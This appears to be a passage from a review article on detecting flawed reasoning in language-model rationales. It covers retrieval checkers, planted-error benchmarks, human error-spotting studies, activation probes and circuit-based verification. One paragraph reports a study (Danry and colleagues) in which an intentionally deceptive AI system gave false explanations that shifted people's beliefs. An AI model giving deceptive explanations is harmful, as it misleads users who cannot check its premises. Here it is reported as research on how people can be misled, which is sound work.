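| SAFE | One relation between two things | Ten passages supplied with the question | The writer must revise the step |
| CheckRLM | Claims in a paragraph | A fixed collection of documents | The text stays as it was |
| ReasonDiag | A sentence | Web search | The sentence counts as an error |
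| *Thinking to Recall* | A single fact | Web search | The checker abstains |

Rejecting unsupported claims makes sense in SAFE, because the supplied passages are supposed to contain everything the answer needs. On the open web, it produces false alarms about true but obscure facts. Leaving unsupported claims in place avoids those false alarms but also lets through invented facts that no page contradicts.

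### Results with retrieval

In Kwon and colleagues' SAFE system, a verifier checks each reasoning step before the model writes the next one. Each step must state a single relation, such as "Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*." If the verifier rejects a step, it explains the fault and suggests a correction, and the model can retry up to three times. The verifier was trained on about 11,500 examples, most of them valid rationales with errors inserted by another model.

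On 3,000 questions that require several facts, SAFE raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points over the best alternative using the same models. Kwon and colleagues had first removed the questions whose passages did not contain a complete path to the answer, which made up 3% to 14% of the benchmarks. The main result therefore shows how well the method works when the passages are known to contain the necessary evidence. Because accuracy measures only whether the answers are right, the result also doesn't show how many of the final rationales were valid.

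CheckRLM, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), has to find its own evidence. After each paragraph of reasoning, one model extracts the claims that matter for the question and searches for each one. It then changes only the wrong words, and the reasoning continues from the corrected text. Checking during the reasoning worked better than checking at the end. In one example, a model named the wrong film director and then gave a birth date. A check at the end corrected the name but left the date unchanged.

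The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 21.8 on five sets of questions without search, 31.6 with one search at the start and 45.4 with CheckRLM. The best competing method, which lets the model search while it reasons, scored 41.5. These scores again measure final answers. Xu and colleagues do not report what share of false claims the system found, or how often it replaced a true claim with a false one. CheckRLM used a model with 70 billion parameters to make the corrections. That model is more than twice the size of QwQ-32B, so some of the gain may come from its greater ability.

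Searching after every step is slow, and irrelevant passages can mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues therefore search only when a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, flags a step as a likely factual error. The model then rewrites that step using the retrieved text. They tested this method on 1,511 difficult clinical cases from a medical journal, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

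| When the model searches | Searches per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 50.3% |
| After every step | 4.4 | 53.9% |
| At random | 2.8 | 55.3% |
| When the probe flags a step | 3.0 | 58.8% |

The probe's timing helped, but random timing gave more than half the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from the collection of facts, which was better matched to the model's upcoming errors than any real library is. GPT-5.1 had written it with access to the questions, the right answers and the model's own reasoning, and with instructions to supply the facts each step needed. Zhao and colleagues then removed statements that gave the answers away.

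They also tried public sources. On 500 of the clinical cases, searching a collection of medical textbooks lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 47.6% with the probe, and to 45.4% when the model searched after every step. On 600 questions from a different medical exam, searching a better-matched reference work raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 11 questions.

Another approach is to generate many rationales and keep those that pass the check. When Gekhman and colleagues simulated this on SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. Keeping every rationale that recalled any facts, true or false, raised it to 30.2%, so checking the facts added only about one percentage point. The benefit to the rationales is clearer, because those that remain contain no claim that the search found to be false.

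Chen and colleagues' ReasonDiag is the only one of these tools with results against sentence-by-sentence human labels. It looks for factual and logical errors together and found 80% of them, but only 31% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its alarms were correct. The labels cover only 13 rationales, so these figures could easily change. ReasonDiag's low precision was partly a choice, because it treats missing or conflicting sources as errors and leaves the final decision to the user.

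## Tests with planted or classified errors, on models and on people

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) gave GSM8K problems to LLaMA-2-7B-chat and sorted its failures by type. In 67.1% of the solutions with wrong answers, every equation was true. In the two most common types of failure, which together made up 47.5% of the total, the model either carried out a wrong plan correctly or misread the question and solved a different problem.

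Hegde then built a detector that looks only at the question and the written solution. It makes four checks:

- Do the equations hold?
- Do the numbers in the solution match those in the question?
- Does the solution ever compute the kind of quantity that the question asks for?
- Does each step use only numbers that the question gave or an earlier step produced?

The detector combines these checks with statistics about the wording and was trained on labelled solutions to predict which answers were wrong. Its AUROC on the 1,319 test questions was 0.741, but it did not help identify wrong plans. It flagged 12% of them, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

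One of the solutions it missed concerns a woman called Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model wrote:

16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82.

All four equations are true. The solution uses every number in the question, each step builds on the one before, and the result is an amount of money, as it should be. The error is in the choice of the first step, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

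Anyone who knows what the numbers stand for can still see the error, because multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense. A current language model would very probably see it too. Hegde did not compare the detector with a language model or a trained process reward model, so the result shows the limit of checking a solution's internal consistency, not of reading it with understanding.

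### Testing a rationale as a program

Hegde's way around this limit is to treat the rationale as a claim about a procedure and try the procedure on a different question:

1. Replace each number in the solution with the quantity it came from. The duck solution becomes a small program: *a* = eggs × eaten; *b* = *a* − eaten; *c* = *b* − baked; answer = price × *c*.
2. Change one quantity in the question. It has to be one that the solution uses and that appears only once in the question.
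3. Run the program with the new quantity.
4. Ask the same model the changed question and compare its answer with the program's.

If the two agree, the test supports the rationale, and if they differ, the test rejects it. No reference answer is necessary. For the duck problem, Hegde made two changes:

| Question | Program's result | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
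| Eggs cost $5 instead of $2 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Ducks lay 32 eggs instead of 16 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

The test correctly rejects the rationale both times, but partly by luck, because the model's new answers, 450 and 72, are also wrong. A valid rationale would have produced a program that gives 45 and 50, and the test would have rejected it too, because those don't match the model's answers.

This explains the test's pattern of mistakes. Hegde could apply the test to 847 solutions. It rejected 83.6% of the wrong ones (81.4% of those with a wrong plan or a misread question), but also 45.5% of the right ones. Its support is more informative than its rejection, since 60.6% of the solutions it supported had right answers, compared with 31.6% of all 847.

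The test can also pass a bad rationale, because it measures whether the model follows the procedure it wrote down, which is closer to faithfulness than to correctness. A model that always multiplied the eggs laid by the eggs eaten would answer 205 and 178, and its rationale would pass. LLaMA-2 makes different mistakes each time, which helps the test catch them. A stronger model answers the changed question correctly more often, which should reduce false alarms, but its remaining errors may be more consistent and so harder to catch.

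The program test looks much better with reliable answers to the changed questions. Hegde calculated these answers from GSM8K's worked solutions for part of the training data. Programs from solutions with right answers gave the right result on the changed question 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for programs from solutions with wrong answers. Some of the other 22.1% may have failed because the rationale was invalid, since a solution that reaches the right number by coincidence should fail when the numbers change. Others may have failed only because the software misread the solution, and the published figures do not separate these two causes.

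### When a flag is worth a retry

Finding an error is useful only if somebody can do something about it. The usual response is to have the model try again, which can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a detector flags *N* solutions and a share *π* of them are wrong, so *π* is its precision. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and *D* the share of flagged right answers that it damages. If the new answer always replaces the old one:

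- Retries repair *NπR* answers.
- Retries damage *N*(1 − *π*)*D* answers.
- The net gain is *N*[*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*].

The gain is positive when *πR* > (1 − *π*)*D*. Moving the terms in *π* to one side gives *π*(*R* + *D*) > *D*, so a flag pays only if

*π* > *D*/(*R* + *D*).

In the experiment, the detector flagged 540 solutions, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (*R* = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the right ones (*D* = 74.6%). At those rates, retrying improves accuracy only if the detector's precision exceeds 85.9%. Its precision was 87.6%, and the net gain was eight questions in 1,319, which could easily be chance. None of the retry methods that Hegde tried improved accuracy significantly.

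Better detection would not have helped much. At the same repair rate, a perfect detector with 540 flags would have gained about 66 questions, or five percentage points. The repair rate was low because only about 16% of failures contained a sound first step followed by a false equation. For the rest, a retry meant starting again on a question the model had just got wrong.

These rates come from one weak model, one set of problems and one way of prompting. The formula is general, but different rates can lead to the opposite practical conclusion. If a stronger model corrected half of its wrong answers on retry and made 5% of its right ones wrong, the required precision would be only 9%, and even a mediocre verifier would be worth using. The formula also measures only whether answers are right, so a retry that replaces an invalid rationale with a valid one but keeps the same right answer adds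 nothing to the gain.

### Models that judge explanations they wrote badly on purpose

Hegde's errors were the model's own. A researcher can also ask for errors, and the simplest way to get a right answer with an invalid rationale is to request one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models do this in June 2026, using questions from general, medical and financial tests. Each model wrote a right answer with a wrong explanation, presented as if it were sound. An example in the prompt answers 2 + 2 with "4" and explains that adding two and two gives five. The same model then read the question and the response, without the instructions, and said whether the answer was right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading. Other versions of the test asked for different combinations:

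| What the model had to write | How often it later agreed with the description |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | 46% |

For right answers with wrong explanations, the rate ranged from 47% for GPT-5 to 100% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for random guessing. The multiple-choice scores cover only questions that the model had answered correctly before judging the explanations.

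GPT-4o's high score and GPT-5's low one may not reflect how well they verify explanations. The expected reply was "yes" in every version, so a model that always said yes would score 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they cannot fully separate such a tendency from consistent judgement. No one checked that the explanations were wrong, so GPT-5 may have scored low because it often failed to write a wrong explanation and then correctly answered "no".

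The low score for incomplete explanations has the same problem, as an example from Mancoridis and Hitzig shows. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. This is a complete justification, because any composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, and the explanation also rules out the other three options. Mancoridis and Hitzig class it as incomplete because it doesn't rule out other divisors such as 5, so a model that correctly called it complete would lose the point.

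A model's consistency with itself is not evidence that it is right. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' overall consistency with their behaviour on clinical cases, the more consistent models tended to repeat more of a set of mistakes that doctors had confirmed. That pattern held across models but not across topics within one model, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

### Omissions that models fill in

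Incomplete reasoning is hard to study because people disagree about what a rationale must spell out. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold avoided part of this problem in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) by using definitions from an international standard, whose wording is already agreed. A definition that lacks an essential condition resembles an argument that lacks a premise, though definitions are not rationales.

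The team used a program to alter 4,618 definitions, either by deleting one phrase or by replacing some words with related ones. Models then judged the original and altered versions. One original definition describes standby redundancy as the use of spare elements "left inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element". The altered version stops at "occurs". GPT-5.2 accepted it and explained that the spare starts up when the primary element fails. It had restored the missing phrase from memory without detecting the omission. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory. The altered version left out where the pages of data go, and the model's explanation supplied the destination.

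A verifier that does this judges a better rationale than the one written. Knowing more makes this error easier to commit, although knowledge helps with almost every other kind of error.

The overall figures are less clear than these examples:

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Deletions caught | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
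| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

Every model caught substitutions more often than deletions, and of the 69 altered definitions that no model caught, 62 had a phrase missing. But most of the models also rejected most of the correct definitions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 83.7% of them, so its high detection rates mostly reflect a tendency to reject definitions whether or not they are correct. Of the six setups tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the accuracies on correct and altered definitions, at only 69%.

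Some of the deletions are also debatable as errors. One definition calls a system conversational if "the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialog". Deleting the words about the user and the system makes the definition vaguer, but many readers would still call it correct. Ejaz and colleagues found that Opus often noticed what was missing and accepted the definition anyway, which may have been too lenient or may have been reasonable.

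### What people notice

Often the only person who checks a rationale is the one reading it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find planted errors, using 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. For each scenario, a model wrote two versions of step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. One version reached the verdict that the dataset's annotators had chosen, and the other reached the opposite verdict.

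Suppose the image shows a woman lifting a parcel from a porch, and the text says that the parcel is her neighbour's and that she did not ask. The researchers left some rationales clean and planted one of three errors in the others:

- **Omission.** They removed a sentence that the verdict depends on, such as the one saying that the parcel belongs to the neighbour.
- **Contradiction.** They reversed a claim so that it conflicts with an earlier one, for example by adding that the neighbour had given permission.
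- **Invented detail.** They added something that is in neither the image nor the text, such as a child watching from the window.

Models and human annotators checked the results. In a sample of 120 altered rationales, the annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8%.

Each of the 800 participants saw one rationale and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements. The columns for right and wrong verdicts use the dataset's labels, which record a consensus rather than a moral fact.

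| Rationale | Flagged | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

People missed about six in ten omissions and about a third of the other errors. The column for right verdicts matters most here because it covers right answers with invalid rationales. There, people missed 69% of omissions and nearly half of contradictions and invented details. A right answer can affect a model's internal judgement of the reasoning too.

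When the verdict was wrong, people flagged more rationales of every kind, including 27% of the clean ones. Some participants probably treated a verdict they rejected as proof that the reasoning had failed. That inference is sensible in mathematics, but in a moral case two people can accept the same facts and weigh them differently.

People who missed an error had an average trust in the system of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean rationales, while those who flagged an error averaged 1.99. The study did not assign people to notice or miss errors, so a low opinion of the verdict could have led people both to flag an error and to distrust the system.

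The wording of the question may also have made people seem less able than they are. Participants were asked about "a factual or logical error", and were not asked whether anything was missing. A missing premise is not obviously such an error, and a reader may supply an obvious premise without thinking about it, as people do in conversation. Park and colleagues suggest this themselves.

### Confident wording

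The researchers also varied the tone of the rationales. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that". People flagged 50.4% of the hedged rationales, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Confident wording made people less likely to report a problem, but agreement and trust hardly changed.

These averages appear to include the clean rationales, since the average for the three planted errors alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. However, tone had its largest effect on omissions, which suggests that fewer false alarms don't explain the whole drop.

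### Models on the same items

Park and colleagues gave the same rationales to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the invented details and only 30% to 68% of the omissions. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which prompt produced these figures, which matters because the prompt made a large difference in a separate comparison:

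| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Definitions of the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the same question as people, the model caught slightly fewer omissions than they did and raised slightly more false alarms. Defining the errors raised omission detection from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. So the model had missed many of the omissions because the question did not say that they counted as errors. When pressed further, the model caught a few more omissions, but it also found fault with half of the clean rationales and missed more of the other errors.

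A developer who knows which errors to expect can write a better prompt, but in ordinary use the troublesome errors are often ones nobody has thought to define.

Asking the model repeatedly does not solve this. In another test, a model judged 50 rationales of each kind five times. It caught the contradictions every time and the invented details 95.6% of the time, but it caught omissions in only 28.4% of its attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the model would have caught 81% of the omissions at least once in five tries. It caught only 42%, because it kept missing the same ones.

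### Why an image makes invention easier to catch

People caught two thirds of the invented details, and models given a suitable prompt caught nearly all of them. This task differs from those in which invented facts were hard to catch, because here the reader had everything needed to judge each detail. If a rationale mentions a child at the window, for example, the reader can check whether the image shows one.

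There was no such check for the false population of Texas. The 66.3% therefore measures how well people judge groundedness and doesn't estimate how often they would catch an invented date, law or medical mechanism.

An experiment by Danry and colleagues (2024) comes closer to that situation. People judged true and false news headlines with the help of an AI system that was sometimes deceptive. A false verdict changed their beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation. Explanations with invalid logic were less persuasive, so people could partly resist bad inferences, but they were much less able to resist false premises they could not check.

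### Ways of displaying the reasoning

A clearer layout might help readers who miss errors in ordinary text. Lim, Shin and Hong tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), using 50 people recruited through class announcements in September 2026. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Participants had to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

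| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People found the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with the plain chain of thought. Slightly more people preferred the format that begins with a plan, although people using it found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time. In the survey afterwards, the series of smaller questions was the most common choice for the best format for locating errors, but people raised the most false alarms with it.

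The samples are too small for a firm ranking. Each person judged one solution per format, and some of those solutions had no errors. Two false alarms in 26 give 7.7% and five in 24 give 20.8%, so the difference between the best and worst formats may be only three people's answers. The gaps in finding the faulty step are larger, but the formats also differ in length and wording, and only two of the six factual problems had planted errors. The safest conclusion is that a format's popularity is a poor guide to how well people can check it.

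The 95.5% success rate also differs greatly from the rates that Park and colleagues found. A wrong sum or a false premise is a specific error that people can point to, and Lim and colleagues told them to look for it step by step. People judging moral reasoning with a missing sentence had no such error to point to and no such instructions.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Researchers who plant errors, rather than relying on natural ones, know what is wrong and where, and can compare a faulty rationale with a clean version of the same text. Because Park and colleagues used random assignment, they can also conclude that confident wording reduced flagging. If they had collected confident and hesitant rationales from models, the confident ones might have been flagged less often because they contained fewer errors.

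Planting errors cannot reproduce the mixture of errors that models make. A benchmark that planted only false equations would represent less than a third of Hegde's failures and would greatly overstate how well the static detector works. Park and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to judge natural rationales, and report that omissions were the most common error in all six models. The ranking may be right, but the judge's false alarms make the error rates doubtful. It flagged errors in 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's own rationales, depending on the prompt used to write them, but with the same judging prompt it also flagged 20% of the clean rationales. Nearly all of the apparent errors could therefore be false alarms, although two annotators agreed with 92% of the judge's labels in a sample.

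A planted error is also surrounded by otherwise sound reasoning, while natural errors can occur in groups and support one another. As with artificial errors in training, a verifier may score well on planted errors and still miss natural ones.

Detection rates from planted errors can still help in deciding whether to act on a flag, if the natural error rate is known. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rationales have a serious omission and the rest are clean. At the rates people achieved, they would flag 39 of the 100 and about 140 of the other 900, so only 22% of their flags would be correct. With LLaMA-2's repair and damage rates, acting on those flags would damage far more rationales than it repaired. With a model that repairs half of its faulty rationales and damages 5% of its sound ones, acting on the flags would be worthwhile, even though most of them would be wrong.

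## Looking for errors inside the model

In each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called *activations*. The model outputs only one token at a time, so most of this information never reaches the text. Suppose a model judges a solution that skips a step but has the right answer. Its activations might contain information about both the gap and the right answer, even if its verdict is only "correct". A verifier that reads the activations could catch a flaw that the model did not mention.

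The usual tool for this is a probe, which in its simplest form is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(invalid) = *σ*(**w** · **a** + *b*),

where **a** is the list of activations, **w** the weights and *b* a constant. Researchers typically train and test it in four stages:

1. They run the model on rationales with known labels and record its activations in every layer, often at the last token.
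2. For each layer, they fit the weights so that invalid rationales get high probabilities and valid ones get low probabilities.
3. They choose the best layer using problems kept out of the training set.
4. They measure the probe's performance on further problems that played no part in the earlier stages.

A common control is to retrain the probe with shuffled labels. This leaves nothing to learn, so accuracy on new examples should fall to chance. If it stays high, the test is faulty, perhaps because it contains near-copies of the training examples. But this control does not rule out superficial cues. If invalid rationales are usually longer, a probe that measures only length will do well with the real labels and fall to chance with shuffled ones, as a genuine error detector would. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text is a better check for such cues.

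### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 mathematics solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. They began with sound solutions and introduced one of four flaws:

- **Missing premise.** They removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the question does not give.
- **Shuffled steps.** A solution about a man watching a 52-hour show adds 22 and 11 hours before it works out where the 22 comes from.
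- **Missing step.** Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15.
- **Circular reasoning.** Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions that assert the answer in academic language instead of deriving it.

The researchers checked every altered solution by hand, a safeguard missing from Mancoridis and Hitzig's test of deliberately wrong explanations. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on flawed solutions with right answers:

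| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| 195 people | 74.5% |

The comparison in the table favors people because they graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on those. People also found fault with about 17% of the sound solutions, while no model did so for more than 9.5%.

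Some of the models' low scores reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. GPT-5.4 noticed that the steps in the 52-hour solution were out of order, called this "not ideal" and gave full marks. Every step was true and nothing was missing, so a lenient marker could agree. The models did worst on missing steps, and people scored close to chance on them. The grading instructions listed logical leaps as a fault, but none of the six worked examples gave a missing step as the reason for a low grade. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the missing subtraction in Henry's problem and assumed that the student had done it mentally. GPT-5.2 similarly restored missing phrases when it judged definitions.

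The circular solutions are less open to dispute, and the models caught most of them. GPT-6 Astra accepted one for a problem in which Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution derives his 20 trucks from an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it does not contain. Still, the solution also includes a legitimate check of the answer, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

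Process reward models had the same weakness, although they are trained on individual steps. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters marked down 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect this is partly because the step labels are based on continuations, and a capable model can often continue to the right answer despite missing or shuffled steps.

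### Does the right answer hide the flaw?

Sun and colleagues propose that the models have an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model works out the answer, finds that the solution reaches the same one, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the reasoning. To test this, they took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the altered solutions.

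They then used *patching*, which changes the model's activations instead of the text. The model reads the original solution, but the researchers replace its activations at the position of the answer with those recorded from the altered solution. Patching every layer reversed 52.2% to 85.6% of the verdicts, while patching only the layer where a probe worked best reversed 14.2% to 47.2%.

These experiments show that the answer strongly affects the verdict. But the altered answer is itself a new error, so the models may reject a solution without finding its original flaw. In one patched example, the model rejected a circular solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, the error the researchers had introduced.

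The researchers used probes to study what happens inside the model. In the main example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they first trained a probe on valid solutions that the model had accepted and invalid ones that it had rejected. The probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions of these two kinds, but fewer than half of the invalid solutions that the model had accepted.

They also trained probes on activations from ten points during the model's written evaluation. For invalid solutions that the model went on to accept, the probes' estimated probability of validity began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer gradually overrides an internal representation of invalid reasoning.

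A simpler explanation is that the probes predicted the model's verdict rather than detecting validity. In their training data, the model had accepted every valid solution and rejected every invalid one, so either kind of probe would do equally well. A probe that predicted the verdict would classify the accepted but invalid solutions as valid, and its confidence would rise as the verdict approached. Accuracy fell to chance with shuffled labels, as it should, but that control cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It also cannot rule out that the probes relied on superficial cues, such as the academic language of the circular solutions.

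Another probe avoided this problem because its training data also included invalid solutions that the model had accepted. According to the main text, its accuracy on those solutions stayed near chance, but a breakdown in the appendix suggests otherwise:

| Flaw | Rejected by gpt-oss-20b | Classified correctly by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
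| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |

If both columns cover the same solutions, the probe must have flagged at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The model's activations would then contain information that the steps were out of order. The model may have failed to use that information, or it may have detected the shuffling but, like GPT-5.4, not counted it as an error.

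### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

A probe can flag an error without giving any idea of what went wrong in the computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to examine the computation itself. Their method, developed at Meta, is called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in four steps:

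1. **Replace the MLP layers.** Each layer of the model contains an MLP, a block that transforms the activations of each token and is hard to interpret. The researchers train a substitute, called a *transcoder*, to produce nearly the same output from the same input. It has 131,072 possible features, but only 128 can be active at a time. This makes it easier to tell what a feature stands for, such as multiplication.
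2. **Trace the influences.** At the end of a reasoning step, a program works backwards from the model's prediction of the next token to find the features and input tokens that influenced it. The result is an *attribution graph*, a network of arrows weighted by the strength of each influence.
3. **Summarise the graph.** The program keeps the parts that account for most of the influence (80%, for example) and reduces them to a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly and in which layers, how densely the graph is connected, and how uncertain the prediction is.
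4. **Classify the step.** A classifier made of many small decision trees uses this list to predict whether the step is wrong.

The method needs the model's activations as it wrote each step, so the team could not use existing collections of labelled text. They had Llama evaluate logical expressions built from "true" and "false", work out arithmetic expressions, and solve GSM8K problems. The table compares CRV with a simple probe and with the best of ten baselines. On all three tasks, the best baseline used only the model's output scores.

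| Task | Wrong steps | CRV AUROC | Best baseline AUROC | Simple probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.2% | 0.7587 | 0.5881 | 0.5291 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.9247 | 0.7645 | 0.5422 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.7017 | 0.6255 | 0.5586 |

CRV ranks wrong steps above right ones much better than the alternatives, but few of its flags would be correct because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it must also flag 37% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so 3% of its flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would be more precise but miss more errors. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across thresholds, was 0.29 for arithmetic, 0.14 for GSM8K and 0.01 for logic.

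In arithmetic, CRV could predict some errors before they appeared in the text. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of one step, CRV predicted errors in the next step with an AUROC of 0.86.

The signs of error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and one trained on GSM8K reached 0.46 on logic, below chance. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as classifiers trained on each task separately, but its score on logic was 0.65 rather than 0.76. CRV can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs labelled examples of each.

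The shape of the graph contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing the measures of shape lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on individual features lowered it to 0.883. A classifier based on the features alone might work nearly as well with less computation. Zhao and colleagues call CRV too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier and present it as a research tool.

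### Correcting a mistake from the inside

CRV can also point to a feature that researchers can change to correct an error. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the last 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 7 to 14 and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

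The multiplication feature clearly helped cause this mistake. But Zhao and colleagues describe only these two corrections and give no success rate. It is also unsurprising that suppressing multiplication led the model to add. Someone still had to identify the feature and work out what it meant.

A more general approach would push the model's activations towards "correct" regardless of the error. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) tested this on a tiny model (3 million parameters) trained to play Countdown and backtrack from dead ends. Probes predicted whether the model's final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a solution. This is less impressive than it looks, because most of the solution is already in the text by then.

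The team used the probes and two other methods to derive "correctness directions", then added these to the activations while the model worked. No method helped consistently. In the main test on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. One probe-based setting corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Researchers can evidently read a property from the activations without gaining a way to improve it.

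### Detecting a planted error and predicting a wrong answer

Simple probes can be very accurate when the error is already in the text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) generated multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong value in an earlier step, for instance by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them. A probe distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five setups, which used Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

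The models' own words gave almost no indication that an answer was wrong. The standard models never expressed doubt in the outputs that the team examined. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave either the lowest or the highest, and their answers were about equally likely to be wrong in both cases. The paper's title refers to this gap between internal signals and stated confidence.

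"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because some of the signal comes from the numbers in the prompt. A probe on activations averaged over the whole prompt reached about 0.91 at layer 0, where the model has looked up each token but not yet computed anything. A wrong value can stand out for superficial reasons, such as being ten times too large. But the probes also detected types of error absent from their training data, including values off by only one, which are harder to explain by surface cues alone.

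The same probes could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. The test was rather weak, since the models solved at most 31% of the problems even in their clean versions, without planted errors. A planted error counted as harmful only if the model had solved the clean version, so few cases could qualify, and problems the model failed both with and without the error counted as unharmed.

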